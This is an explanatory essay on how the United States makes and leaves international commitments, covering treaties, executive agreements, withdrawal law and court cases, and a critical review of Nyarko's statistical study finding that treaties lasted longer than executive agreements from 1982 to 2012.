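# How long American promises last: executive agreements, ratified treaties and statutes, from the Iran deal to AI

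## How the United States makes international promises and who can end them

A president can make a promise to another country as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate; as an executive agreement, which does not; or as a political commitment, which neither side means to be legally binding. Congress can back any of these with a statute. Between 2017 and 2026 the United States withdrew, or announced that it would withdraw, from several of these kinds of commitments, including the Iran nuclear deal, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the INF and Open Skies arms control treaties. Governments considering agreements on artificial intelligence therefore have reason to ask whether a Senate vote or a statute would make an American promise last longer. The exits alone are not enough to answer that question, because the promises differed in legal form and presidents had different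 reasons for leaving them.

### The forms of agreement

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but American lawyers usually use the word only for an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have consented. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, follows the American usage.

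The executive branch negotiates treaties, and the Senate normally sees them afterwards. George Washington went to the Senate in August 1789 to ask for advice on proposed treaties with the Southern Indians, and observers reported that he vowed never to discuss a treaty there in person again. Senators now influence treaties mainly by attaching conditions to their consent. A reservation changes what the United States owes, an understanding clarifies how it interprets a provision, and a declaration records a position on policy. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. With all 100 senators present, consent takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can stop a treaty.

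A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary legislation, which means simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature (or a vote to override a veto). Congress can legislate after the negotiation, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement, so that members vote on a text they can read. It can also authorise the president in advance to conclude agreements on a subject. The Second Congress did this in 1792 for the exchange of mail with foreign post offices, and the CLOUD Act did so in 2018 for agreements on sharing data. Nyarko notes in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* that advance authorisation is much more common. A foreign government learns less from it about the support behind a particular deal, since the Congress that passed the statute may have sat decades before anyone drafted the agreement.

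Sole executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments or to command the armed forces, and do not need Congress's approval. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was one. Sole executive agreements are legally weaker where the president's authority over the subject is unclear, and Mulligan finds it uncertain whether courts would give effect to such an agreement if Congress opposed it. Presidents also make executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty, for example to settle the details of running a military base abroad.

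Some recent agreements fit none of these categories well. The Obama administration defended its power to join an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly by citing statutes that already let it carry the agreement out, although none expressly authorised it to conclude one. It made similar arguments for the Paris Agreement. Critics replied that the power to make an agreement is different from the power to carry it out, and must come from the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress.

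A political commitment creates no obligation under international law. The 1975 Helsinki Accords, signed by 35 states, contained political commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. Presidents claim authority to make such commitments without Congress. Senators have objected, especially where a promise involved American forces, and in 1969 the Senate passed a nonbinding resolution that a "national commitment" requires action by both the president and Congress.

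Courts have done little to police the choice among the binding forms. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court called the matter a political question and declined to decide it. The State Department considers eight factors when choosing a form, including the risk to the nation as a whole, past practice, Congress's preference and the proposed duration. Custom also guides much of the choice. Presidents have usually sent mutual defence, extradition, human rights, tax and arms control agreements to the Senate, while large trade agreements have gone through both houses. A 1961 statute generally bars the executive from committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation. In 1972, Congress used legislation to approve the first agreement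 with the Soviet Union to limit strategic offensive weapons, a five-year stopgap while the two governments negotiated a permanent one.

Treaties are now a small minority of American international agreements. Mulligan reports an estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of the total. Between 1980 and 2000 the United States concluded 375 treaties and 2,744 other binding agreements, so treaties were 12 percent. According to Nyarko, the Senate approved 19 treaties during the Obama administration. Executive agreements are hard to divide further, because the president's source of authority is often mixed or unclear. A postal arrangement counts the same as a military alliance in these figures, so they are a poor guide to how many of the important promises are treaties.

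Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding political commitments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and that many of the most consequential recent American agreements have been wholly or largely non-binding. Their two databases contain more than 3,000 examples, including joint statements, communiqués and formal arrangements between departments and their foreign counterparts. It is hard to say precisely how fast the total has grown, because the executive branch kept no central record. A 2022 law now requires the State Department to report non-binding instruments to Congress if they could significantly affect foreign policy, but exempts those based on military or intelligence authorities.

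### What an agreement changes at home

Treaties and executive agreements bind the United States equally under international law. Whether a provision in either also binds an American company or agency depends on whether it is self-executing. A self-executing provision has the force of federal law as soon as the agreement takes effect, while courts cannot enforce a non-self-executing one until Congress passes implementing legislation. Courts treat a provision as non-self-executing when the text shows that the parties did not intend direct enforcement, or when the Senate made that understanding a condition of its consent.

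Some subjects seem to need a statute whatever the treaty's wording. Lower courts have held or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, create crimes or raise taxes, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. A treaty that depends on publicly funded inspectors, or on criminal penalties for private firms, would therefore need a statute passed by both houses even after 67 senators had approved it. For example, Congress passed an act in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the use of chemical weapons. Federal prosecutors later used that act to charge a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the act narrowly and ruled that it did not cover her conduct.

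In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not use a memorandum to turn an obligation under a non-self-executing treaty into law that state courts had to follow without Congress. The international obligation still remains. If an agreement requires legislation and Congress passes none, the United States may be in default to its partners even though no one has broken domestic law.

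Congress can also undo an agreement's domestic effect. Self-executing treaties and congressional-executive agreements rank equally with federal statutes, and when two rules of equal rank conflict, courts apply the later one. An ordinary statute can therefore override a treaty within the United States, even though two-thirds of the Senate approved the treaty, but the country still owes the other parties what it promised. Sole executive agreements rank lower, and courts have held that they yield to conflicting federal statutes on subjects the Constitution assigns to Congress. One exception is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld an agreement on Iranian assets despite a possible conflict with a statute, because Congress had long acquiesced in presidents settling claims this way. A political commitment does not change anyone's legal powers or duties, so an agency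 can act on one only by using authority it already has.

### Leaving under international law

A binding agreement commits the country, whoever is president. Treaty law requires parties to perform their agreements in good faith, and an election does not excuse them. A new president therefore inherits a predecessor's sole executive agreements just as much as treaties from the 1950s. A president who dislikes an inherited agreement can renegotiate it, leave it lawfully or break it. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, distinguishes lawful exit from breach. A state that leaves under an exit clause announces its departure and ends its future obligations, and it faces different sanctions and reputational effects from a state that stays in and violates the terms. A political commitment places no legal obligation on a new president, though abandoning it may have moral or diplomatic consequences.

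The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified it, but American courts and the executive branch generally treat many of its provisions as customary law, which senators have been less willing to do. Four of its articles matter most for leaving a treaty.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave an agreement in the way the agreement provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If an agreement has no exit provision, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party that has such a right must give twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes Article 56 as an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the convention, wanted to list the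 kinds of treaty that a party could leave, such as alliances and trade agreements, and the kinds that would continue indefinitely, such as disarmament treaties. The final text has no such list, so disputes depend on what the parties intended, which is often ambiguous. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw, and North Korea later resumed reporting under it. The United States also tested Article 56 when it left an optional protocol that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over consular disputes. Its notice to the UN purported to take effect immediately rather than after twelve months.

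Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke the breach to suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if it is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If a treaty has many parties, the others must agree unanimously to expel the violator or end the treaty, though a specially affected state may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

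Article 62 allows a party to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced, or use the article to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary. International lawyers interpret such claims narrowly, and a change of government or of policy preferences would not normally come close to meeting these conditions.

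Governments seldom need these last two articles, because so many agreements contain a withdrawal clause. A government that wants to leave usually sends a short letter to the other parties, or to the government or organisation that keeps the official text. This starts a notice period, most often six or twelve months. The government must still meet all its obligations during that period, and it can revoke the notice at any point before the exit takes effect. After that date it has no further obligations under the agreement but remains responsible for earlier violations. Some clauses also bar withdrawal during an agreement's first years. Most do not require a government to give reasons for leaving. Arms control treaties are the main exception, and even there the departing state generally judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough.

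Exit clauses are common but far from universal. Helfer cites a 2010 study that found them in 60 percent of 142 randomly chosen agreements, though more than half of the security agreements had none. An earlier survey, of agreements registered between 1967 and 1971, found them in nearly 90 percent. States use them only occasionally. Helfer identified 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, concentrated in 191 of the 5,416 agreements he examined, or 3.5 percent.

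An ordinary withdrawal clause requires six or twelve months' notice, so a president who decides early in a four-year term to leave an agreement can complete the exit long before the next election. A successor who wants to return may then have to start again with the other parties and perhaps the Senate.

### Why the power to leave went to the president

International law determines when the United States may leave a treaty, but not who in the American government decides to leave. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but contains no procedure for ending one. One reading treats treaties like statutes, which only the body that made them can repeal, so the Senate or Congress would have to approve an exit. Another treats them like senior appointments, which require the Senate's consent but which the president can generally end alone, so the president could leave a treaty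 without asking the Senate or Congress.

Congress declared the country's treaties with France void by statute in 1798, and through the nineteenth century the Senate or both houses usually took some part in ending treaties. In the twentieth century presidents increasingly acted alone, partly because the United States withdraws from a treaty by sending a diplomatic note, and the president controls diplomatic communications. Once the note has gone out, the notice period runs unless someone stops it. Opponents in Congress must assemble a majority, and probably override a veto, before the period expires. If they can't, only a court could still intervene.

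President Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing and gave notice ending the 1954 mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, which either party could leave on one year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that the president needed legislative approval to end the treaty, but the court of appeals reversed that ruling and upheld Carter's action. On December 13, 1979, with less than three weeks of the notice period left, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment without hearing argument and ordered the suit dismissed. A majority of the justices did not agree on the reasons.

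Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Potter Stewart and John Paul Stevens, considered the dispute a political question that no court should decide. He relied on *Coleman v. Miller*, a 1939 case in which the Court left Congress to decide whether a state could ratify a constitutional amendment after rejecting it. He reasoned that the Constitution gave the Senate a specific role in making treaties but none in ending them, and that different treaties might call for different procedures. He thought the argument for keeping courts out was stronger than in *Coleman* because this dispute involved foreign relations, and stronger still because it involved a promise to defend another government by force.

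Justice Lewis Powell, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldwater v. Carter*, also voted for dismissal, but only because the suit had come too early. He thought courts should stay out "unless and until each branch has taken action asserting its constitutional authority". The Senate had debated a resolution that would have required its approval for ending a defence treaty, but had never held a final vote on it. Powell rejected the political-question argument because he considered interpreting the Constitution to decide which branch holds a power to be ordinary judicial work. He gave the example of a president who announced that a defence treaty would take effect although the Senate had rejected it. Under Rehnquist's reasoning, he wrote, a court could not intervene even then, though the text of the Constitution plainly supplies the answer.

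Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result without giving reasons. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Byron White, wanted full argument before the Court decided anything. Blackmun dismissed concerns about the approaching deadline because, if the president lacked the power to end the treaty, the notice had no legal effect and there was no deadline.

Only Justice William Brennan reached the merits. He agreed with Powell that courts can decide which branch the Constitution has entrusted with a decision. He would have upheld Carter because the president alone recognises foreign governments, and ending the defence treaty was a necessary part of recognising Beijing. The treaty had assumed that Taiwan's government was the legitimate government of China. That reasoning does not extend to most treaties, since the United States rarely leaves a treaty because it has recognised a different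 government.

Four justices thought the courts could never hear such a case, while Powell left open the possibility that they could if Congress confronted the president by taking a formal position. None of the nine wrote that presidents have a general power to end treaties. The president still got his way in practice, because the Court's refusal to rule left his notice standing, and the defence treaty with Taiwan ended on schedule.

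The next prominent suit, over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, also failed. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from building defences against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. Neither house of Congress voted to stop the withdrawal, which took effect in June 2002. Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House sued, but a federal district judge, John Bates, dismissed the case in December 2002. He held that the members lacked standing, the legal entitlement to sue, and, citing *Goldwater*, that the matter was a political question. Wachtel observes that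 the two decisions leave unclear what a challenger would have to show to overcome these obstacles, and that there is almost no controlling precedent on the underlying question.

The *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018) is the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which courts often consult but need not follow. It concludes from established practice that the president may withdraw the country from a treaty when the treaty's terms or general international law allow it, but it gives no support to breaking an agreement. It does not call the president's power exclusive, so it leaves open whether Congress could restrict that power by statute, as members have since tried to do, or whether the Senate could restrict it through a condition on its consent.

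The other forms are less disputed. Mulligan finds it generally accepted that a president who can make a sole executive agreement or a political commitment alone can also end it alone, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on ending executive agreements. Where an agreement rests on a statute or an earlier treaty, that source may set the terms of exit. For instance, the legislation under which the United States joined the World Health Organization reserved a right to leave on one year's notice. The table assumes that no special statute or Senate condition applies. It lists the domestic statutes behind an agreement in a separate row because a president's notice to foreign governments does not repeal them.

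| Form | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, on established practice; the Supreme Court has never decided the point | After the notice period in the treaty, usually 6 or 12 months; 12 months if the treaty has no exit clause but implies a right to leave |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Usually the president, though the authorising statute may set other terms | After the notice period in the agreement or the statute |
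| Executive agreement under an earlier treaty | Usually the president, within the terms of that treaty | After the notice period in the agreement or the earlier treaty |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | After any notice period in the agreement; the Vienna Convention's rules apply if it has none |
| Political commitment | The president alone | Immediately |
| Implementing legislation | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto | As long as it takes to pass a repeal |

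## Whether treaties last longer than executive agreements: the theories and the record from 1982 to 2012

A president can usually end either a treaty or an executive agreement without asking Congress, so the law on withdrawal gives little reason to expect one to outlast the other. Scholars writing before the exits of 2017 to 2026 still disagreed about which was more reliable. The main attempt to settle the question with data is Nyarko's study of agreements the United States made between 1982 and 2012. He found that treaties lasted much longer, but scholars who responded to the study gave good reasons to doubt that the treaty form was the cause.

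### The rival predictions

Oona Hathaway argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States could and should use congressional-executive agreements for nearly everything it does by treaty, partly because they are more reliable. As Nyarko recounts her argument, a president can go back on a promise after ratifying a non-self-executing treaty by failing to get the implementing legislation it needs, or by not trying very hard to get it. When Congress approves a finished congressional-executive agreement, it can put the implementing rules in the same bill. Hathaway also expected presidents to find it harder to leave an agreement that both houses had approved than to leave a treaty.

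Her argument about exit is the weaker of the two. Jean Galbraith pointed out that a withdrawal clause lets a later president leave an agreement of any form easily and lawfully, and Curtis Bradley challenged the claim that the law makes treaties easier to leave. Her stronger argument, about implementation, concerns compliance more than durability. Swaine pointed out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, a response to Nyarko, that a treaty can stay in force even if Congress never implements it.

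Lisa Martin reached the opposite conclusion in a book, *Democratic Commitments* (2000), and an article published in 2005. She argued that seeking a two-thirds vote in the Senate puts a political burden on presidents that only those who mean to keep the promise will accept. A foreign government can therefore take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the president means to keep it. She tested the idea on 4,953 agreements concluded between 1980 and 1999, and found that the value of the relationship explained which of them became treaties, while the party balance in the Senate did not. She measured value by whether an agreement was multilateral and by the size and wealth of the partner's economy. These are rough measures, and a president might have other reasons for using a treaty with a large and rich country.

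Yoo (2011), in *Rational Treaties*, thought that a Senate fight over a treaty gives foreigners a different kind of information. His main example is a territorial dispute between the United States and China. Each side's bargaining position depends on how likely it thinks it is to win a war, and each has reasons to exaggerate its chances. The public fight for Senate approval reveals what American officials believe about their chances, which makes it easier for the two sides to find a division of the territory that both prefer to war. That information doesn't show whether the United States will keep the bargain. On that question Yoo agreed with Hathaway that congressional-executive agreements are harder to end than treaties, and so he expected them to produce more stable cooperation.

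Many political scientists assumed that the form made no practical difference. In their view, which Martin called the evasion hypothesis, a president with enough support in the Senate uses a treaty, and a president without it calls the same promise an executive agreement. Lawrence Margolis examined agreements from 1943 to 1977 and concluded that the distribution of seats in Congress explained the choice. Hathaway put more weight on habit. After the Second World War, Congress wanted lower trade barriers and gave presidents authority to negotiate them, so executive agreements became normal for trade. Human rights agreements were more controversial, and Congress was unwilling to let them pass by simple majorities. She thought these customs had continued after the reasons for them were gone.

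If evasion or habit explains the choice between treaties and executive agreements, the two should last about equally long when they cover similar subjects and were made under similar political conditions. Martin's theory predicts that treaties will last longer even then.

### When seeking 67 votes is a signal

In the signalling argument, a foreign government can't observe how serious an American president is about a promise, and any president can claim to be serious. That government will offer more in return if it expects the promise to last, so a president who intends to keep the promise wants to do something that a less committed president would not bother to copy.

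Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign government trusts treaties more than executive agreements, and that this extra trust is worth 2 units a year to the United States for as long as the agreement lasts. A committed president expects to keep the agreement for eight years, so the extra trust is worth 16 units. An uncommitted president expects to drop it after two years, which makes the trust worth only 4. Winning 67 votes in the Senate takes 10 units' worth of time, favours and concessions to senators. The committed president therefore gains 6 units by seeking a treaty, while the uncommitted one would lose 6 and makes an executive agreement instead. Because only the committed president chooses a treaty, the foreign government is right to trust treaties more.

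The example works only if a president must give up between 4 and 16 to win the vote. If a friendly Senate would approve the treaty for 3, both presidents would ask for a vote, and the foreign government would learn nothing from it. If the president must give up 20, neither would ask, and a committed president would have no way to show that commitment.

The difficulty of getting a treaty through the Senate may have moved towards that upper limit. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith calculated that President Obama sent the Senate an average of 4.75 treaties a year and that the Senate approved 39 percent of them, both by far the lowest figures since the Truman administration. Nyarko counted 524 executive agreements that Obama's government concluded in his first term, and Obama was very probably committed to at least some of them.

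The signal from choosing a treaty should be clearest when the alternative takes little political effort. The usual congressional-executive agreement needs no new votes, because Congress has authorised it in advance. An agreement that both houses approve after the negotiation does take some effort from the president, though normally less than a treaty.

A costly signal differs from tying hands because it does not make leaving any harder later. In the example, the president has already spent the 10 units by the time the Senate votes. The signal also concerns only the president who signs. A successor did not spend those units and may want something else. Predicting what the next administration will do therefore requires a further assumption, such as that a promise with 67 votes behind it has support in both parties that will survive an election. Martin also suggested that senators could suffer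 politically for abandoning a commitment they had publicly backed. If so, a treaty would tie hands a little as well as send a signal.

Nyarko adds that treaties could be more reliable even if they were no harder to make than executive agreements. Children take a "pinky swear" more seriously than an ordinary promise because they usually keep pinky swears, even though linking fingers takes no effort. Similarly, presidents who have kept their treaties have a reason to keep reserving them for serious commitments. On this account, a president who began using treaties for casual promises would damage the reputation that earlier presidents had built.

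### What happened to 7,966 agreements

Nyarko studied what happened to agreements after they were made, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at when presidents chose each form and tried to infer their motives. He used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list of American agreements, and a commercial guide that records which entries disappear from one year to the next. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. The guide also gives the number that the Senate assigns to each treaty it receives, which let him separate treaties from executive agreements. The list omits secret agreements.

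The data cover 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012, of which 5 percent, or about 400, were treaties. About 20 percent of all the agreements ended during the period. The average agreement was observed in force for 15.3 years, and those that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. These figures imply that a little over 1 percent of the agreements in force ended each year.

Treaties made up 94 percent of extradition agreements, 17 percent of human rights agreements, about 5 percent of trade agreements and 1 percent of defence agreements. Nyarko took this as evidence against the theory that custom explains the choice between treaties and executive agreements, since treaties were the exception even in human rights. Swaine replied that such totals count important and minor agreements alike. Presidents could make most human rights agreements as executive agreements and still follow a firm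 custom of sending the major conventions to the Senate.

Comparing average lifetimes would mislead, because most of the agreements were still in force when the data ended in 2012. An agreement signed in 2010 and still in force then had lasted at least two years, but its full lifetime was unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and Nyarko used their methods. These methods estimate the hazard, which is the rate at which agreements still in force end at a given time.

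His main tool was the Cox proportional hazards model, which has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h(t) is the hazard for an agreement of age t, and h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can rise or fall with age in any way. x describes a feature of the agreement, such as whether it is a treaty (1) or not (0), and β measures that feature's effect on the hazard. Being a treaty multiplies the hazard by exp(β) at every age. If β is zero, the form makes no difference, and if β is −1.2, a treaty's hazard is about 30 percent of an otherwise similar executive agreement's.

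Nyarko estimated the model five times. He began with the form of the agreement alone, then added controls for the president and 38 subject areas, and then for the partner country. Further versions accounted for divided government and the Senate seat share of the president's party, or for a score measuring how easily the president could get legislation through. He calculated the score by multiplying each party's seats by the unity of its voting, then subtracting the opposition's result from that of the president's party. If the president's party has 55 seats and votes together 90 percent of the time, and the opposition has 45 seats and votes together 80 percent of the time, the score is 49.5 − 36 = 13.5.

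Treaties had a significantly lower hazard in all five versions and in a different statistical model designed for yearly data. These results are fairly strong evidence against the simplest forms of the evasion and habit theories. They also count against the expectation that executive agreements would last longer on average. They do not test Hathaway's worry about treaties that Congress never implements, because those treaties remain on the State Department's list.

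*Treaties in Force* does not list sole executive agreements separately. If they were unusually short-lived, they could have produced the whole gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements. Earlier counts put them at 5 to 6 percent of all agreements. Nyarko therefore assumed the worst case, that the shortest-lived agreements were all sole executive agreements, and dropped up to 10 percent of the sample. Treaties still lasted substantially longer than the remaining executive agreements.

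Nyarko also tested Martin's explanation. If treaties last longer because they are hard to get through the Senate, the gap should be wider for agreements made when the president was weak there. When the president's legislative score was below zero, a treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's (a coefficient of −1.315). When the score was above zero, it was about 31 percent (−1.171). The difference is in the direction Martin predicted, but it is small. Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary, because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 Senate seats and no president could have won a treaty vote without the other party.

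The version published in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2019 also compares treaties with agreements that Congress approved by statute after the negotiation. Nyarko searched for these agreements by hand, using a list of statutes that Hathaway had compiled, which limited this part of the study to the years up to 2000. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"*, reports that these agreements may last about as long as treaties, while those that Congress authorised in advance tend to end sooner. This suggests that a vote in Congress on the finished text may matter more than whether the threshold is two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. But there were very few agreements approved after negotiation. Only five of the statutes did not concern trade, and Nyarko describes just one of those, on nuclear cooperation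 with China, as simply carrying out an agreement.

### Turning hazards into probabilities

Nyarko illustrated his result with a "typical" agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. His 2018 draft gives two pairs of figures for it, both of which he calls probabilities of breaking down. The first pair is 0.14 for a treaty and 0.4 for an executive agreement, and the second is 0.15 and 0.5. His conclusion uses the second pair as the probabilities that an agreement made in 1982 had ended by 2012. At most one pair can give those probabilities correctly.

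The likely explanation is that the second pair are cumulative hazards. A cumulative hazard, H, adds up the hazard over every year that an agreement could have been in force. It is larger than the probability of ending, because the hazard in each year applies only to agreements that have survived until then. Suppose that 10 percent of the agreements still in force end each year. Over five years the hazards add up to 0.5, but 100 agreements shrink to 90, 81, 73, 66 and finally 59, so only 41 have ended. When agreements can end at any moment and not just once a year, the exact relation is

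S = exp(−H)

where S is the probability that an agreement is still in force. The probability that it has ended is 1 − S. Putting Nyarko's second pair of figures into the formula reproduces the first pair.

| For a typical agreement, 1982 to 2012 | Treaty | Executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard, H | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Probability of having ended, 1 − exp(−H) | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Probability of still being in force, exp(−H) | 0.86 | 0.61 |
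| Average hazard per year, H ÷ 30 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Two other details in the draft fit this reading. In a Cox model, the ratio between two cumulative hazards must equal exp(β). Here the ratio is 0.15 divided by 0.5, or 0.30, which is between the 0.27 and 0.31 that Nyarko's coefficients imply for weak and strong presidents. The draft also describes 0.14 and 0.4 as the chance that an agreement that had held until the end of the period would then break down. That would be a risk for a single year, and 40 percent is not credible when only 20 percent of all the agreements ended over three decades.

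The abstract of the 2019 article reports that treaties are more durable but gives no figure, so it can't be used to choose between the two readings. The arithmetic better supports the reading that about 14 percent of typical treaties and 40 percent of typical executive agreements would have ended within thirty years. That gap is still large, though smaller than the one in the draft's conclusion.

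The "typical" treaty in this comparison, a defence treaty with Mexico, is close to hypothetical because only 1 percent of defence agreements were treaties. The estimate for it therefore depends mostly on how long treaties on other subjects, such as tax and extradition, lasted compared with executive agreements. The yearly averages also don't show whether the risk of an agreement ending changes as it ages.

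### Agreements that ended as planned

Nyarko's method treats every disappearance from the State Department's list alike. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that governments often intend an agreement to end on a fixed date, and that the study ignores this. She compares an agreement that lapses once its work is done to a cast that comes off when a broken leg has healed.

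Many executive agreements belong to a series. For decades the United States sold surplus crops to developing countries under short agreements that a 1954 statute had authorised in advance. It made four with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and inedible tallow, and some later ones left out the tobacco and tallow. The two governments cooperated throughout and changed the terms as supply and demand changed. In Nyarko's data, an arrangement renewed every five years for thirty years would count as six agreements, at least five of which ended, while a treaty that ran unchanged for the same period would count as one agreement that survived.

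Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a promise more believable. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep coffee prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could all accept quotas that would expire, and the parties changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over the life of the agreements. Koremenos doubts that the United States would have joined a coffee cartel with no end date. The United States joined the coffee agreement by treaty, so executive agreements are not the only commitments with expiry dates.

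But her own data suggest that they are much more common there. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and had separate teams code the problem each agreement addressed and its terms. The United States was a party to 76 of them. Among these, the executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with conditions the parties could not predict, and far more likely to have a fixed term. The sample is small and covers a longer period than Nyarko's, but the association was strong enough that chance is a poor explanation for it.

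Nyarko's partial answer, as Swaine reports it, was that an expiry date can itself reflect doubts about reliability, since governments that distrust each other may prefer a short commitment. That is plausible in some cases but hard to believe for crop sales, where prices change every season. Swaine adds that even where doubt explains a short term, the doubt may have been about the other country's reliability.

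Dropping the shortest-lived 10 percent of agreements does not answer the objection, because many of the remaining agreements could also have ended on schedule. A better test would be to check each agreement for an expiry date and count only the departures that came before it, so that a five-year agreement that lasted five years would not count as a broken promise. Commercial databases hold the full texts of many American agreements, so the work looks feasible. Planned expiry could explain a large part of the gap between 14 and 40 percent, but nobody can say how much until someone does this work.

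*Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended, and even an unplanned ending may have little to do with the United States. The other party may have left, or both may have agreed to end the agreement or replace it. A foreign government deciding whether to trust Washington would most want to count the times the United States went back on its word, but these are only some of the endings. The list can also overstate how well agreements have held up, because a treaty that the United States violates, or that everyone has forgotten, may stay on it for decades.

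Durability is also a poor measure of how much a country has promised, because a vague promise is easy to keep for a long time. Koremenos points to the convention against racial discrimination, a treaty with no end date that in her view required little change in American behaviour. She thinks the United States had to do more under the coffee agreements while they lasted. Governments can also show that they are serious by accepting outside monitoring, dispute settlement or penalties, and they do this in both treaties and executive agreements.

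### Who chooses the treaty form

Signalling theory assumes that the president chooses the form of an agreement and that the foreign government pays attention to the choice. The history of arms control gives only limited support to either assumption. Nyarko and Martin cite cases in which a foreign government supposedly wanted a treaty. Swaine reexamined three of these cases and found that it was often American senators who had insisted on one.

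- For the second agreement on limiting strategic arms, signed in 1979, the Senate forced the change from a congressional-executive agreement to a treaty. Soviet officials had objected to something else, a plan to put some commitments into a separate short-term protocol.
- In negotiating the 2002 treaty on strategic nuclear reductions, the United States first proposed that each side make a non-binding pledge. Russia wanted a binding agreement, but it was again senators who wanted it to be a treaty.
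- The Philippines did want the US Senate to consider an agreement on American military bases. The United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate's opposition proved fatal to the agreement anyway.

If senators demand a vote mainly on agreements with large consequences, treaties may last longer because they deal with matters that both countries expect to care about for a long time. The same agreements might have lasted just as long in another form. Swaine thinks this explanation is especially plausible for agreements with many parties. About 20 percent of them were treaties, compared with 5 percent of the whole sample, and an agreement is harder to replace when dozens of governments have to approve the new text.

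Nyarko acknowledges in the published article that he can rule out this kind of selection only by assuming that his controls capture every relevant difference between the agreements, which nobody can verify. As evidence that the problem is limited, he notes that adding controls for subject did not change his estimates much. For selection to explain the result, differences between two tax agreements would have to matter more than differences between a tax agreement and an arms control agreement. That may well be true, since a routine update to a military base agreement and a mutual defence pact both count as "defence" but have very little else in common.

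Presidents may sometimes choose treaties for lower-priority agreements, which is the opposite of what the signalling model predicts. Taylor, in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, describes how the Senate handled several prominent agreements while she was a counsel to its Foreign Relations Committee. One was the convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which President Obama submitted as a treaty and the Senate did not approve. Its supporters presented it as a restatement of existing American law. Cohen hypothesizes from her account that presidents may risk a Senate vote when an agreement is a lower priority, and avoid one when they need the agreement to take effect soon. A president may also want senators to share the political responsibility. If Cohen's hypothesis is right, a foreign government that takes a treaty as proof of presidential commitment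 will sometimes be mistaken.

Nyarko's study shows convincingly that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, but it doesn't establish why. If the Senate process itself makes promises more durable, turning an executive agreement into a treaty should lengthen its life. But changing the form would do little if presidents and senators reserve treaties for agreements that would have lasted anyway.

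### What data ending in 2012 leave out

Nyarko stopped at 2012 because the State Department published no separate editions of its list for 2013 and 2014. Without them, he could not tell in which year an agreement from that period had ended. His data therefore exclude the exits that began in 2017, and they start too late to include the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The INF and Open Skies treaties, signed in 1987 and 1992, were still in force in 2012 and so would count as survivors.

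Adding the US exits from those two major arms control treaties would barely change the average, because two endings among about 400 treaties are half a percentage point. The average mostly reflects agreements on subjects such as extradition and tax, which seldom become an issue in a presidential campaign. It is therefore not much of a guide to the next major arms control treaty.

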